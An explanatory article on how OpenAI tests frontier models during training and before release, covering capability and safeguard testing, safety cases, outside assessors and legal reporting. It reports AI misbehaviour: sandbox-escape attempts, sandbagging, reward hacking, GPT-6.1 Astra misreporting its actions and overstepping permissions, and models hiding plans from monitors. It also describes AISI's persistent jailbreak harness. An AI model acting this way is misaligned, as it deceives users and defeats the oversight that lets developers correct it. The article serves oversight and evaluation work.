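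Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches the framework's "High" capability level, OpenAI has to put sufficient safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. A test of an unfinished checkpoint can therefore interrupt development.

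Tests before internal use have to cover what the model might do on its own initiative. OpenAI points out that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without a malicious user, both inside the company and after release.

A training run can continue after a bad result. Suppose agents try to break out of the sandbox in 0.1% of rollouts at one checkpoint and 0.4% at the next. The developer could repair the tasks that reward these attempts and continue, return to the earlier checkpoint, or stop. OpenAI used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence about alignment while its largest planned run was on hold in August 2026. Smaller runs carry less risk, but they may not reveal behaviour that appears only at a larger scale.

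If a checkpoint wrote training data or graded other models' work, its faults may already have spread, and returning to an earlier checkpoint will not undo that. OpenAI wants training systems to make every such use easy to trace, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September guidelines.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

OpenAI's guide for outside testers separates three kinds of claims that a test can support: what a model is capable of, how well its safeguards work, and how it compares with other models. The capability claim "This model cannot break into a well-defended network" is only as strong as the tester's effort to make the model succeed.

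The tester first needs a strong harness. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's practice networks when the harness used compaction, a method of keeping the important context as a session gets longer. Without compaction, the tester could have mistaken lost context for a lack of skill. OpenAI asks outside testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, since customers can use the same interface.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success. The calculation assumes independent attempts at one task, but an attacker who learns from each failure would do better.

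Few developers can run thousands of long attempts at every task, so OpenAI suggests that they also report the expected cost of one success. If an attempt costs $20 and 1% of attempts succeed, a success costs $2,000 on average. A table of success rates would show the model failing 99% of the time, but a criminal group could afford $2,000. If the model is still improving when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a lower bound.

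The tester then has to find out why the attempts failed. The model may have refused the task or underperformed on purpose, or the system may have killed its container. None of these failures shows that the model lacks the skill. The tester can reduce refusals by using a version of the model without refusal training, but has to report how many remain.

False passes make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after it stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. Overestimates like this can lead a developer to restrict a model more than necessary. When the aim is to rule out a danger, however, a false failure is worse, because it can lead the developer to release a model that has the dangerous skill.

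Finally, the developer needs a margin for later improvement, because new harnesses can make a released model more capable without further training. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on a model's capability. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

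OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly measure proxies for a dangerous capability, such as performance on related practice tasks. A low score can help rule out the capability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. After a high score, OpenAI seeks more evidence from expert attackers and more expensive outside evaluations. It bases its final judgement on all the evidence, so readers can't work out the decision from the scores alone.

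### Testing whether safeguards work

In a safeguard test, the tester assumes the model has the dangerous skill and tries to get past its filters, refusals and monitors. A good result supports release only with the safeguard settings used in the test. The test doesn't measure what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards or stole the model.

Safeguards look stronger than they are when testers use weak attacks. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that kept applying the method across turns, even after the safeguards blocked a request. A tester who typed each request by hand might have missed how well the attack worked over a long session.

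An unrealistically large budget can make an attack look more likely than it is. OpenAI therefore asks testers to describe the attacker they have in mind and how much effort that attacker could make. If a test covers only a customer with a few hours to spare, the result does not apply to a government hacking team.

A developer deciding whether to continue a training run also needs to know what the model tends to do. Tests of capability and safeguards do not measure this.

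### How OpenAI decided on two Astra models

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra show what an outsider would need to find in a system card.

By 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In response, OpenAI paused internal activities involving the model if they did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and had monitors check all the model's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work to secured environments.

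In September, OpenAI released Astra in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that the first users included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to widen access after seeing how the model performed with this small group. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also limited the model's cybersecurity features and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work on finding and fixing weaknesses.

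OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to put the same base model through more RL training. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

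The two decisions differ because limiting access can reduce the risk from a dangerous skill, but it helps less against a model that deceives its users, since trusted customers would be exposed to the deception too.

An outsider can check little of this. The passages that thezvi quotes give no rates for either problem, so a reader can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 was. They also don't show whether both models had the same harness and tasks. OpenAI declined to name the organisations that got Astra first, so it is hard to ask them about the model. OpenAI also said, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards in its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know how many times OpenAI replayed the activity and how often the model tried the attack again.

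### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

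OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges with each gain in capability.

A case for continuing a run might rest on three claims:

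| Claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to leave its sandbox | Tests of recent checkpoints and reviews of training transcripts | The model behaves better when it recognises a test |
| The sandbox and network would stop an attempt | Failed attempts by recent checkpoints to break out | Testers overlooked a service that the sandbox can reach |
| Staff would notice an escape in time to stop it | Alarm drills and replays of past incidents | The model acts without revealing its plan in its reasoning |

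Unlike a list of test scores, the argument shows what each result is for and which results matter most. If the evidence for the first claim is weak, the argument depends on the other two, and new checkpoint tests that the model can recognise won't strengthen it much.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines ask of the test system:

- AI agents and people review the training tasks, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
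- Developers track how often models recognise tests, and set levels that block further progress.
- Automated graders do not see the model's reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors.
- Checkpoints from frontier runs attack the sandboxes and every service that a model could reach during training, including web caches.
- Transcripts go into write-once storage, so neither an agent nor an employee can change them afterwards.
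- A live monitor catches as many misaligned actions as possible, alerts a person on call and can pause the run.

A monitor that misses very little will also raise more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of 100,000 harmless rollouts, staff have 100 alerts to review. Under the guidelines, the run should pause automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This protects against an absent reviewer, but each pause delays training, so managers have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. The safety case should therefore record any change to the alert threshold.

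According to IT之家, the people with a veto would include the head of the research team or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In their performance reviews, leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and any incidents. Thezvi's outline of the guidelines also includes "pre-mortems", in which, before a run begins, people set out objections and ways it could fail.

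thezvi considers the guidelines much better than current practice but insufficient for a very advanced system. He would add vetoes for the board and for ordinary technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That is a sound proposal, because a developer that counts only successful escapes learns nothing from the attempts that came before. In 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the package mirror weeks before the breach of Hugging Face.

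The guidelines cover only RL training. A developer would need a separate argument for internal use and another for release, because staff and customers give the model access it does not have in a training sandbox.

### When the developer judges its own test

The usual objection to these decisions is that the company that earns money from the model also builds the test, runs it, reads the transcripts and decides whether the result is good enough. Anyone with a veto also works for the company, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

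The cancelled GPT-6.1 release is some evidence that internal tests can stop a product. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI may have had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. A model that customers wanted but internal reviewers rejected would be a stronger test of the process. The pauses in training come closer, since OpenAI says they put it at a competitive disadvantage.

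Competition makes voluntary commitments fragile. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. In December, it proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a shared capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

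OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a model that had become much more capable as an agent. The perplexity figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

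### What outside assessors can see

Outside assessors can give a judgement that the developer does not control. GovAI, a research organisation, argues that assessors embedded in a company can examine risks that depend on its internal systems (in a summary listed beside its *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*). An outsider with access only to the finished model could not examine a training sandbox or an alert procedure.

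The arrangements at OpenAI in 2026 gave outsiders very different access:

| Assessors | What they examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, July–August | Internal monitoring, with access to code, documents and some staff | One researcher from each group, accompanied on site and using OpenAI's devices |
| Apollo Research, from November | Whether models could work covertly against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses the staff they speak to and may withhold some information |
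| METR, from November | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, from November | Gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire, from November | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish findings |

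The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their public summary. Apollo has better terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

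If Apollo's only source for a claim is a conversation with an OpenAI employee, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule protects readers from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep some true information out of the report.

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Findings on the other claims depend partly on the claim about detection, because a search of internal transcripts could miss plans that a model did not write down.

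Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and often approves their team members. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. In September, Altman had promised access like an employee's, and thezvi also concludes that the November agreements fall short of that promise. METR had proposed the same access to code, including training code, and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have.

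Limited time restricts what assessors can do, even with good access. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than a human researcher. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

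An audit in the strict sense also needs a standard to judge the company against. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute will help industry develop practices that could become formal standards, but that it does not seek to impose them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Until a common standard exists, assessors and developers have to agree on the questions case by case, and two favourable reports may not mean the same thing.

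### Legal duties to test and report

OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the basic requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI describes the California law as covering catastrophic risks and the European code as covering systemic risks. The framework combines both kinds of risk, including the risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

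Under the framework, OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a document that the European code calls a model report and the California law calls a transparency report. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. For example, a developer might accept a risk because a sandbox has no internet access. It would then have to reconsider if staff connected the model to the web.

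OpenAI updates its report on a model under the EU rules if it has reason to believe that the original justification no longer holds, for instance after further training, wider use or a serious incident. It decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It may skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year and checks whether incidents meet the legal criteria for reporting to the authorities.

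These rules let outsiders read a company's own account of its tests, which is not an audit. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek input from independent evaluators, but it does not promise to do so for every model. The company separately committed to independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

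Courts may become another check. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. These are allegations, but a court case could force a company to produce records it did not intend to publish, which is another reason to store transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

### The record behind one result

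OpenAI's guide asks reports to state the claim, the tasks, the system under test, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance and the checks on validity. The following record fills in these items for an invented test of whether a model can take over a practice server:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot take over servers of this type with a budget of $50 per attempt |
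| Version | Checkpoint of 3 March. The released model had two more weeks of training |
| Settings | Highest reasoning effort, Codex harness with compaction, no refusal training, filters off, monitors on |
| Environment | Disk image and grader versions, resource and time limits, network access only to the target |
| Attempts | 40 tasks with 25 attempts each |
| Exclusions | Two tasks, because the reference solutions failed. The record names both |
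| Failures of the test system | 36 attempts. All rerun, and four still without a result |
| Refusals | 12 attempts |
| Result | No successes in the remaining 934 attempts |
| Validity checks | Two people read 100 transcripts. The model mentioned a test in 9 of them |
| Transcripts | A random sample of 20, plus the five attempts that came closest to success |

This record shows that the claim is too strong. If every task were equally hard, 934 failures would put the success rate below about 0.3%. But the tasks probably differ in difficulty, and a model that fails one task 25 times could still have a success rate of up to 11% on it. The released model also had two more weeks of training than the tested version, so the developer should repeat at least part of the test on the final version. If the two excluded tasks were among the easiest, leaving them out also made a success less likely.

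The sample transcripts let a reader check the developer's descriptions of the attempts. An outside assessor should draw the random sample, because a developer could pick attempts in which the model looks harmless. The attempts closest to success show what stopped the model. The claim is better supported if the model never found the weakness than if it found the weakness but ran out of time, because in that case more time might be enough for it to succeed.

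Some transcripts contain working attack methods or confidential code, so a developer can't publish all of them. It can give the full set to an assessor and publish edited copies, with a note wherever it has removed something. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the complete files when the test ends. Anyone who later gets access to the files can recompute the fingerprint to check whether they have changed.
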